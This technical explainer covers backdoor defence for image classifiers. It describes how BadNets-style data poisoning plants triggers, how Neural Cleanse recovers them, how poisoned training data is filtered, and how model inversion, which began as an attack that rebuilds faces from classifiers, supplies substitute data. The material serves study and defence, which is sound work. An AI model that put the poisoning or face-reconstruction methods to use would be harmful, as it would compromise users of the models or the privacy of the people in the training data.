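# Recovering backdoor triggers from a model with training data rebuilt by model inversion

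## Backdoors and the reconstruction of their triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs correctly, but when the trigger is placed in the corner of any of them, it assigns the target class, a label the attacker chose beforehand. Trigger inversion is a defender's attempt to recover the trigger from the finished model. The defender searches for one change to the input that sends many different inputs to the same class, and treats an unusually small change as suspect. The search requires a set of clean example images, which defenders do not always have, and since DeepInspect (2019) several methods have instead used images rebuilt from the model itself. How well the trigger can be recovered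 from rebuilt images depends on how the search uses them.

### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who cannot afford to train a neural network and either outsources the training or downloads a pretrained network. The user holds back some labelled images and accepts the network if its accuracy on them is high enough, so the attacker has to return one that passes this check but misbehaves when the trigger is present. The user also fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and must use the same weights for both normal classification and the backdoor.

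The attacker poisons the training data by stamping the trigger on copies of a random share of the training images, giving the copies the label the attacker wants, and adding them to the training set. The attacker then trains the model more or less as usual. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels as the trigger on handwritten digits, and a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on American traffic signs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) still describes BadNets as using the textbook trigger, a small white square. Two years after BadNets, Wang, Yao and colleagues re-created the attack in *Neural Cleanse* with a white square in the bottom right corner. They chose a target class at random, relabelled the stamped images to it, and made these images 10 to 20% of the training data.

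Two numbers describe how well such an attack has worked. Attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues got these figures:

| Task | Classes | White square / image (pixels) | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Clean accuracy, honestly trained model |
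|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 4×4 / 28×28 | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 4×4 / 32×32 | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 5×5 / 55×47 | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24×24 / 224×224 | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

The user could notice the backdoor only from the gap between the last two columns, which is at most 2.62 percentage points, and would normally have no honestly trained version of the model to compare with. In the original digit experiments, Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of source and target digit and found that the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 points above the honest network's, and sometimes below it. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit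 sign with 95% confidence.

These classifiers are small by present standards, and attackers have since developed alternatives to the fixed patch. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* lists triggers that blend into the whole image, warp it, or differ from one image to the next. It also lists attacks that edit the weights directly in under 100 milliseconds, without data or retraining. Trigger inversion is still easiest to explain with a fixed patch.

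### Why a backdoor leaves a shortcut

The stamped training images come from many classes and share only the white square and the label. The simplest way to fit them is to learn a detector for the square whose output outweighs all other evidence in the image. Gu and colleagues found signs of such detectors. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was present. These neurons still fired after the upper layers were retrained on Swedish signs, and the trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

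Wang and colleagues turned this into an inequality. Write $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ for the size of the smallest single change that moves every input into class $t$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the planted trigger. Then

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left half is nearly true by definition, since the trigger is itself a change that moves (almost) every input into $t$. The right half is an empirical assumption. If the class of fours has no backdoor, for example, one fixed change has to mask the features that identify sevens and twos, and add enough features of a four for the model to classify both as fours. That probably takes many more pixels than a small trigger does, but how many more depends on the data.

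This assumption can fail. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs, the recovered change no longer stood out once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for the digits, which have only ten classes, and 39% for the face model, which has 1,283. A backdoor that works only on inputs from certain source classes also does not satisfy the inequality, because no small change moves *all* inputs. To find such backdoors, they searched separately for each pair of source and target class, which takes correspondingly more computation.

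### The search in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse takes each class $t$ in turn and supposes that it is the target. It then looks for a pattern $\Delta$, which is a full-colour image, and a mask $m$, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position and determines how much of the pattern shows there. Stamping them on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. At $m=1$ the pattern replaces the pixel completely; at $m=0$ the original pixel stays. Real patch triggers are all-or-nothing, but fractional values make the expression differentiable, so that gradient descent can adjust the mask smoothly. The quantity to minimise is

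$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(t,\, f(x')\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $f$ is the suspect model, with frozen weights, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model confidently assigns $x'$ to class $t$. $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of overwritten pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each pixel is penalized. Wang and colleagues write "for $x\in X$" beside the formula, while Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), who reuse the method in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, write out the sum. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the run so that more than 99% of the images in $X$ end up in class $t$. A model with $N$ classes yields $N$ candidate triggers, all of which work, and the class whose mask is unusually small is the suspected target of the backdoor. On the face model with 1,283 classes,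 the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card.

For the four models in the table, the recovered trigger sat in the same place as the planted one and sent more than 97.5% of images to the target class. It did slightly better than the real trigger, as expected, because the search optimises for this. It was also smaller, with masks that summed to 12.00, 14.71, 22.79 and 171.11, compared with planted squares of 16, 16, 25 and 576 pixels. On colour images, many of the recovered pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on $m$ removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

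The gap was much wider on two face-recognition models backdoored with the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons inside the network. In both models the recovered pattern appeared in a different part of the image from the planted trigger, and in one its mask size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger. So even with real clean images, the search returns the smallest pattern it finds that sets off the behaviour, which need not be the attacker's. That pattern can still be good enough for repairing the model. After one pass of fine-tuning on images that carried the recovered trigger and kept their correct labels, the planted trigger's success rate was at most 6.70% in all six models.

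*UNICORN* (2023) traces most later inversion methods back to Neural Cleanse and its assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, except for large language models, where they consider traditional detection methods obsolete.

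### Where the images enter

The clean images appear in exactly one place in the objective: the term $(1-m)\odot x$ inside $f$. The model supplies $f$, the search supplies $m$ and $\Delta$, and $\lambda$ is a setting. The images are therefore the only thing the defender has to bring from outside. Their true labels play almost no part, except that an image already in class $t$ is useless for finding a way into $t$. (Labels do matter for the repair step.)

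Differentiating the loss for one image shows what $x$ does there. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stamped image $x'$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta} = m\odot g(x'), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = \sum_{\text{colours}} g(x')\odot(\Delta - x).$$

The image determines where the search takes the gradient, and the network's sensitivity to a corner pixel depends on the rest of the picture. The image also appears directly in the difference $\Delta - x$. If the corner of $x$ is already white, overwriting it with white changes nothing, so that image does not push the mask to grow there. In the digit images the corner is always dark, so the difference is about as large as it can be. Photographs are a harder case, and *Isolate Trigger* (2025) treats the features of the source images as interference that a faithful reconstruction has to remove.

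The sum over $X$ matters because, with a single image, the optimal solution would be a small change tailored to that image, known as an adversarial example, which would probably fail on other images. Each additional image rules out patterns that work only against some backgrounds. Wang and colleagues used the training images for $X$, and reached the same verdicts when they used half of the test images instead. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) list clean samples among the method's requirements, and note that DeepInspect avoids this requirement by recovering a substitute training set from the model. In the formula, such a method leaves $f$ unchanged but replaces the images in $X$, which changes the background of every stamped image.

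### Universal adversarial perturbations

A model with no backdoor at all can also have one small change that upsets its answers on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single image $v$ that, when added to natural images, changes the predicted label $\hat{k}$ for most of them. They set two conditions:

$$\lVert v\rVert_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

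The perturbation $v$ must be small and must change the label on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images. The algorithm goes through a set $X$ of images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks the result back to the permitted size. On six ImageNet classifiers trained without backdoors, a perturbation of at most 10 brightness levels (the images reach about 250) changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of images not used in the search.

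Many such perturbations exist. Each reshuffling of $X$ gave a different one, with almost no overlap between any two. They also transfer between models. One computed on VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, and *BackWeak* (2025) still describes transfer between architectures as typical. How well they work depends on $X$ too. One computed from 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30% of new images, compared with 78.9% for one computed from 10,000.

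Gu and colleagues described adversarial perturbations as bugs in honestly trained models and backdoors as something an attacker put there. Wang and colleagues likewise assigned universal perturbations to a different threat model, one with an uninfected network. This distinction describes attackers correctly, but the search for a trigger does not use it. Searches for triggers and for universal perturbations both look for one small change that alters the model's prediction on nearly every image in $X$, and no term in the Neural Cleanse objective refers to anything planted. Neural Cleanse relies on this, because the candidate it returns for every class *without* a backdoor is a universal perturbation aimed at that class. *TIJO* (2023) makes the connection explicit by adapting a search for universal adversarial triggers in text to reconstruct planted triggers in models that handle images and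 text together.

The penalty on the mask makes the search favour concentrated patches, because a faint change spread over the whole picture incurs a large penalty. Shifting every pixel of a 224×224 image by 10 levels would take a mask summing to at least roughly 2,000, compared with 576 for the white square on the PubFig faces. However, a network without a backdoor can also be vulnerable to concentrated patches.

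Whether the search finds the trigger or a natural perturbation depends on which changes the model's prediction more easily. *Universal Soldier* (2023) describes a small test on handwritten digits in which the search, run without a limit on mask size, tended to return a class's own distinctive features for clean classes and the trigger for the backdoored one. According to the same paper, a class in traffic-sign or larger datasets may have features strong enough to yield a perturbation about as small as the trigger. A similar problem appeared in the original Neural Cleanse results on the 1,283-class face model, where the method flagged the infected class and 23 others that nobody had attacked. Wang and colleagues attributed this to those classes being more vulnerable than the rest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen a related pattern in GoogLeNet, where universal perturbations pushed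 most images into a few dominant labels, perhaps because those labels occupy large regions of image space.

Such findings may still matter to a defender. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that a model picks up by itself from its training data "natural Trojans", such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and they warn that an attacker could exploit these much like planted triggers. But a natural perturbation is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know whether the model was tampered with or what the attacker's trigger looked like. A reconstructed trigger with a small mask and a high success rate can still be a natural perturbation.

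## What clean data costs the defender

Neural Cleanse needs images to stamp its candidate triggers on, and how hard those images are to get depends on the defender. A company that scraped its training set from the web has plenty of images but can't trust them, while someone who downloads a finished classifier may have none.

| The defender holds | Typical case | Possible defences |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect training set | A company trains its own model on scraped or crowdsourced data | Finding and discarding poisoned examples, then retraining |
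| A small clean reference set | A customer kept some test images before outsourcing the training | Trigger inversion, fine-tuning, unlearning |
| Only public data of a similar kind | A user downloads a model with a private training set | The same, with public images instead; model inversion guided by an image generator trained on them |
| Only the model | An auditor receives the weights and nothing else | Looking for anomalies in the weights; model inversion followed by trigger inversion |

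Unlearning, the repair step of Neural Cleanse, fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images that carry the trigger. Model inversion searches for inputs that the model assigns to a given class, to rebuild data like the model's training data.

Many defenders are in more than one of these situations. *SCR* (2026), which presents a method for finding poisoned examples, assumes the defender has both the suspect training set and a small labelled clean set, and describes this assumption as common in earlier work. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 defences and finds that nearly 60% work on a model after training. It calls access to some clean held-out data a standard assumption in the literature, so a defender with only the model is the exception there.

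Public data can be enough to repair a model. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) repaired backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They distorted 20,000 photographs from the public ImageNet collection to disturb the model's internal representations as much as possible, then trained the model to undo the disturbance. This brought the attack success rate below 1% for six attacks on two versions of CLIP. But CLIP recognises everyday objects, and the test images also came from ImageNet. There may be no public collection that fits a classifier for rare medical scans, for example, as well.

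### Cleaning a suspect training set

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two widely used cleaning methods from 2018, both begin by training a network on the suspect data, backdoor included. They do this because poisoned images stand out much more in a network's activations than in their pixels. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy using activations, but only 58.6% using raw pixels. Their method has five steps:

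1. Train the network on the whole suspect set.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned, discard or relabel it, and retrain.

The decision in step 5 is difficult because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it classified the removed images. If the attacker had stamped nines and labelled them as zeros, the new network mostly recognised them as nines. This test requires another training run, but the tests without retraining were less clear-cut. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was as low as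 0.09 for a poisoned class and as high as 0.11 for a clean one. Cluster sizes could also mislead, because one clean class split 30/70 and a class with 30% poison split 29/71. To repair the network, Chen and colleagues relabelled the poisoned digits and continued training on them for 14 epochs (passes through the data). Retraining from scratch on the full set took 80 epochs.

Spectral signatures replace the clustering with a score. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of a late layer for image $x_i$, and $\bar R$ their average over all images with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compute the direction $v$ in which the activations of that class vary most, and give each image the score

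$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The trigger moves all poisoned images in roughly the same direction, so $v$ tends to point towards them and they score highest. The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many top-scoring images from every class, and retrains from scratch. Tran and colleagues prove that the poisoned images separate if

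$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the mean activations of clean and poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. With a tenth as much poison, the means have to be about three times as far apart for the guarantee to hold.

The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned images in one class, the rule discards 375 images from each class, so at least 3,500 of the discarded images are clean. In one run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained in the training set. After retraining, the model assigned only 2.00% of trigger-carrying images to the target class, compared with 1.20% for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on clean images did not fall.

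Other attacks are harder to filter out. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that poisoned images with plausible labels that resemble legitimate data defeat both simple label checks and plain spectral filters. When Abad and colleagues retested spectral signatures, models often kept their clean accuracy, but the backdoors remained active. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a related clustering method separated the images poorly when the trigger was a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores for clean and trigger-carrying sets overlapped almost completely, although it tested natural weaknesses, not planted backdoors. Researchers still adapt the spectral method to new settings, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature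 in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does for models of program code.

Most of the computing time goes into training. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) needed 5,411 seconds on one graphics card to train on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and another 15 seconds to compute the spectral scores. Retraining roughly doubles the total time, to about three hours. Someone who has only the finished model can't use either method, because they have no training set to clean.

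### When the reference set contains poison

A defender who picks a reference set from suspect training data may include a few poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues deliberately added such images to the reference sets of several defences, including the repair method I-BAU and the repair step of Neural Cleanse. Wang, Cai and colleagues did the same with GARD. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) did so with a detector that uses a trusted set to flag suspicious inputs.

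| Defence | Poisoned images in the reference set | Measure | Clean set | Poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, repair | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate left | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, repair | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate left | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| GARD, repair | 2 added to 20,000 | Attack success rate left | 0.82% | 68.68% |
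| Functional attribution | 5% | Detection score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.984 | 0.931 |

A single poisoned image raised GARD's figure to 19.03%. Its clean accuracy stayed between 60 and 61% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The test was harsh because both poisoned images went into the target class, which had only 20 clean examples. Repair methods are vulnerable because they fine-tune on the reference set, and fine-tuning on a poisoned image trains the backdoor into the model again. The functional attribution detector lost accuracy only gradually and was almost unaffected by images with a different trigger from the one under test.

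Zeng and colleagues evaluated Neural Cleanse by measuring the repaired model, not the recovered trigger. Stamped images probably harm the search for the trigger less than they harm the repair. The model already assigns a stamped image to the target class, so the image has a loss close to zero and hardly affects the mask when the search tests that class.

Checking the images by hand does not reliably remove the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. The experts missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed both image and label, and more than 86% when the labels were still correct. Even the lower miss rate leaves about 11 poisoned images in a set of roughly 830, or 1.3%, which is a larger share than the one that defeated I-BAU.

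Their own automatic method, Meta-Sift, did much better. It looks for a split of the suspect data where a network trained on one part does badly on the other, which should happen when one part is clean and the other contains the poison. It took about 500 seconds to select 1,000 unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images under each of twelve attacks. Abad and colleagues found that on ImageNet it was the only defence they tested that removed the backdoors and kept the model usable, but on the smaller CIFAR-100 it stopped the hardest triggers only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) found that defences designed for clean data worked about as well on images separated from a tenth of a poisoned training set as on a genuinely clean 5%. Filtering is therefore a workable option for a defender who holds the training set.

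### What a substitute dataset avoids and what it adds

A substitute dataset consists of labelled inputs that the defender produces by model inversion and uses in place of a clean reference set. The defender then does not have to obtain images, filter out poisoned ones or label the rest. Each search starts from a chosen class, which serves as the input's label, so the labels are the model's own and no person has checked them. Producing the dataset does not remove the poisoned examples from the original training set, and the model keeps its backdoor until a separate repair removes it.

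Model inversion adds to the defender's computing time. Zeng and colleagues timed it when they tested it as a way to filter training data. They rebuilt a typical image for each CIFAR-10 class and kept the training images closest to it. The inversion took 300 seconds, or 30 per class. At that rate, the face model with 1,283 classes would take nearly 11 hours, about twice as long as the Neural Cleanse search on it, and would produce one image per class. This estimate is very rough because hardware and image size differ.

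Neural Cleanse needs gradients from the model, and a defender who can compute them already has the access needed for model inversion. A defender who can only send inputs and read outputs has to estimate gradients from many queries or use a method that doesn't need them.

The rebuilt images are also less natural, because an input can get a high score for a class without looking like a photograph of it. This matters because the trigger search is sensitive to the images it runs on. In the filter experiment, under one attack that left the labels correct, all 100 images that the filter chose for the target class were poisoned, perhaps because the rebuilt image reflected the trigger as well as the class. A random choice would have included about 10 poisoned images.

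### How often a defender has no clean data

Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic when models circulate through public repositories such as Hugging Face. The developer may treat the training set as a trade secret, or may not be free to share it because it contains faces or medical records. Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked them. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the demand for ever larger training sets pushes developers to automate and outsource data collection. Chen and colleagues objected in 2018 to defences that required 10,000 to 60,000 trusted digit images, citing the cost of verifying data.

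However, a reference set doesn't have to come from the training set, and the sets defenders need have become much smaller. Abad and colleagues themselves recommend using other images from the same distribution, and even the user in BadNets had some labelled images. Zeng and colleagues put the usual requirement at under 1,000 images. Some methods start from a single clean image, and others mix one clean image per class with inverted images. Collecting new images also largely avoids contamination, since an attacker who poisoned the training set normally can't influence photographs the defender takes later.

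The clean set doesn't have to cover every class. When Wang, Cai and colleagues removed all images of the target class from GARD's data, the repair still worked, leaving an attack success rate of 0.03%. Trigger inversion makes little use of true labels, so photographs of strangers might be enough for a face-recognition model. Unlearning with those photographs would be harder, because the model has no correct label for a stranger's face.

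The case for a substitute dataset is therefore strongest when an outsider has to check many models. Someone scanning a public repository would need a different reference set for almost every classifier, and some uploads may come without a description of their classes. Model inversion can at least run automatically on each model.

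## Model inversion: rebuilding training-like data from a model

Model inversion uses gradient descent on the input, as trigger inversion does, but it looks for a complete image of one class instead of one change that works on many images. In the notation of Neural Cleanse, it solves

$$\min_{x}\; \ell\big(t, f(x)\big).$$

The image $x$ is now the unknown, so the defender can start without any images. But the formula doesn't require the solution to look like a training image, and most later work on the method has tried to add this requirement.

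### A privacy attack on face recognition

Model inversion began as an attack on privacy. In 2014, Fredrikson and co-workers studied a model that suggested doses of the drug warfarin, and showed that someone who knew a patient's dose and other details could infer a genetic marker by trying every possible value. That approach cannot work for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the trial of every value with gradient descent on the model's confidence. To rebuild the face of person $t$, they minimised

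$$c(x) = 1 - f_t(x) + \mathrm{AuxTerm}(x),$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that $x$ shows person $t$. AuxTerm stands for anything the attacker knows in advance, such as a blurred photograph of the person. An attacker who knows only the name sets it to zero. The search starts from a black image and takes up to 5,000 steps of size 0.1, stopping early if the cost has not improved over the last 100.

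They tried this on three small networks trained on photographs of 40 people, and asked crowd workers to match each rebuilt image to one of five photographs. With the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, workers found the right person up to 87% of the time, and each image took 1.4 seconds to rebuild. The other two networks had hidden layers and classified faces more accurately, but their rebuilt images were faint or blurred and took 10 to 20 minutes each.

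### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has just two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's confidence in class $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

The search starts from the grey image $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the confidence is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. The gradient of $f_t$ there is $f_t(1-f_t)\cdot(2,-1)$, or about $(0.470, -0.235)$. One step of size 1 therefore leads to $(0.970, 0.265)$, where the confidence is 0.84. If the search keeps both pixels between 0 and 1, three more steps bring it to $(1, 0)$, where it stops with a confidence of 0.88. Without those limits it would never stop, because a brighter first pixel always raises the confidence.

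This calculation didn't use the training images. If all the real images of the class lie near $(0.7, 0.3)$, the model's confidence in them is only about 0.75, and a search that started from one of them would move away from it. An input with high confidence is well on the class's side of the decision boundary, but it isn't necessarily typical of the class.

Confidence also leaves most of the image undetermined. The images $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ look quite different, but both get a confidence of 0.73, as does every image on the line between them. A colour image of 64×64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so fixing one confidence value leaves 12,287 directions in which the image can vary.

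### Why searching pixels gives noise

A deep network assigns high confidence to a huge number of images, hardly any of which look like photographs, and the search can return any of them. The loss function has no term that ties a pixel to its neighbours, so gradient descent changes each pixel in whatever way raises the score. The network provides little guidance because it only had to learn enough to tell the classes apart. For example, a face classifier can recognise someone's nose without having learned that a face has exactly one nose. The search can also get stuck in the loss function's many local minima.

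In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran Fredrikson's search on three deep face-recognition networks trained on images of 1,000 celebrities. The rebuilt images were meaningless patterns. The attacked network assigned all of them to the intended person, but a separately trained face classifier recognised that person in essentially none, so the search had found adversarial examples. DeepInspect's substitute images came from the same kind of pixel search, and in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) describe the results on colour images as noise-like.

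One remedy is to directly penalise unnatural image features, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Plug-In Inversion* that such penalties need careful tuning for every network. They instead apply a fixed set of image augmentations during the search, and they used the same settings on a wide range of classifiers, including vision transformers.

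DeepInversion (2020) uses the batch normalisation layers found in many networks. These layers store the average and variance of each internal feature over the training images, and DeepInversion looks for images that reproduce those statistics. An, Tao and colleagues applied it to faces in *MIRROR* (2022). The default settings gave what looked like random noise, and after tuning they got recognisable facial features, but with overlapping faces and misplaced eyes. The stored statistics describe each feature separately and contain little information about where features belong relative to each other. Networks without batch normalisation layers, such as VGG16, have no such statistics to match. Still, pixel-space methods such as DeepInversion are the natural choice for a defender who has the model but no suitable public data.

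### Searching a generator instead

Zhang and colleagues avoided the noise problem by no longer searching over pixels. Their method, generative model inversion (GMI), uses public auxiliary data, which are freely available images similar in kind to those in the private training set. For a face classifier, these can be unlabeled faces of other people.

The public images train a generative adversarial network, which has two parts. The generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks. GMI then freezes both and searches for the latent vector

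$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z}\; \underbrace{-D(G(z))}_{\text{prior term}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\big(-\log f_t(G(z))\big)}_{\text{classification term}} .$$

The prior term penalises images that look artificial, and the classification term penalises images that the attacked model doesn't assign to class $t$. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. They ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the lowest classification term.

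In the two-pixel model, suppose that the pixels of public images always add up to 1 and the first lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A generator trained on these images would produce $G(z) = (z, 1-z)$ for $z$ in that range. The confidence becomes $\sigma(3z-1)$, and the search ends at $z = 0.8$, which gives the image $(0.8, 0.2)$ and a confidence of 0.80. The pixel search reached a higher confidence, 0.88, but this image is much closer to the real ones at $(0.7, 0.3)$. It still isn't typical, because it lies at the edge of the generator's range.

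By the chain rule, the slope along $z$ is $g_1 - g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the slopes for the two pixels. If the model's gradient favors brightening both pixels equally, the slopes cancel and $z$ doesn't change, because the generator can't produce an image with both pixels brighter. Peng and co-workers described the same filtering in real generators in 2025. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports that Peng and co-workers also found that inversion succeeds more easily when the model's gradients already point along images the generator can make.

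Zhang and colleagues counted a rebuilt face as a success if a separate classifier recognised the intended person:

| Attacked network | Pixel search | Generator without the attacked model | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The middle column is for faces produced using public data alone. They looked realistic but showed the wrong people, so GMI's success must come from information in the attacked network. More accurate networks also gave better reconstructions, the reverse of what Fredrikson and colleagues saw. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an idealised attack, a more predictive model reveals more about its classes, so the blurred faces of 2015 were probably a failure of the search.

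The public data can be quite different from the private data. Using only the digits 0 to 4 as public images, GMI rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 with 80% success, compared with 40% for the pixel search. For a chest X-ray classifier, with scans of other conditions as the public images, GMI had 71% success and the pixel search had 14%. This partly addresses the worry about rare medical scans, although the public and private X-rays came from the same collection.

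Reducing the public set to a tenth of its size lowered success by at most 7 percentage points. Changing its source had a larger effect. In one series of face experiments, success fell from 77–81% to 48–56% when the public faces came from a different collection, in which more people wore sunglasses. Rotating the faces upright and cropping out the background raised it to 66–70%.

### Mirror and Plug & Play

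GMI's images are only 64×64 pixels. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, attributes this limit to the small, poor-quality datasets on which attackers trained their own generators. Generators pretrained on large datasets allow images of up to 224×224 pixels.

An and colleagues found that a more powerful generator alone did not solve the problem. In an ordinary generator, latent vectors that produce similar features, such as similar noses, are scattered across many small regions, so gradient descent easily gets stuck. Their method, Mirror, uses StyleGAN, which converts the latent vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ that controls coarse and fine features of the image. Similar features lie closer together in the space of $w$, but a search there can reach vectors that no natural image would have. Clipping $w$ to a plausible range works badly because its values follow an irregular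 distribution.

Mirror's solution is to go back one operation. StyleGAN computes each entry of $w$ by multiplying negative values by 0.2 and leaving positive ones unchanged. Before that operation, the entries roughly follow bell curves. After every gradient step, Mirror undoes the operation, clips each entry to within one standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its usual mean $\mu_i$, and applies the operation again:

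$$p_i = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}^{-1}(w_i), \qquad p_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(p_i,\, \mu_i-\sigma_i),\, \mu_i+\sigma_i\big), \qquad w_i = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(p_i).$$

Mirror also switches off random neurons in the attacked model at each step, so that the image can't depend on a few low-level features that happen to correlate with the class. Without this, the rebuilt person sometimes had the wrong gender even when the model was highly confident. Other face classifiers recognised the intended person in Mirror's images about 15 times as often as in images from earlier methods.

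*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) is designed to reuse one generator for many models. GMI trains its generator partly on the attacked network's features, and a successor, KEDMI, uses that network's predictions on the public images, so each new target needs a new generator. Plug & Play uses a ready-made StyleGAN2, which only has to match the target's domain, such as faces. This removes most of the preparation for a defender who scans a repository with hundreds of face classifiers.

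Plug & Play makes three other changes to the search:

- It randomly crops each generated image before passing it to the model, so an image has to get a high score in many versions. Adversarial patterns are less likely to survive this.
- It replaces the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss at the target class's output is $f_t - 1$, which shrinks from $-0.38$ at a confidence of 0.62 to $-0.01$ at 0.99. The search almost stops while the face may still be wrong. The replacement, a Poincaré distance, keeps a useful gradient for longer.
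- It produces many candidates and keeps those whose scores hold up best under random transformations.

The last step is necessary because the attacked model's confidence doesn't show which images are good. Struppek and colleagues present three quite different faces that the model all scored close to 1.0, though none resembles the intended person. An and colleagues saw the same problem in most of the methods they compared.

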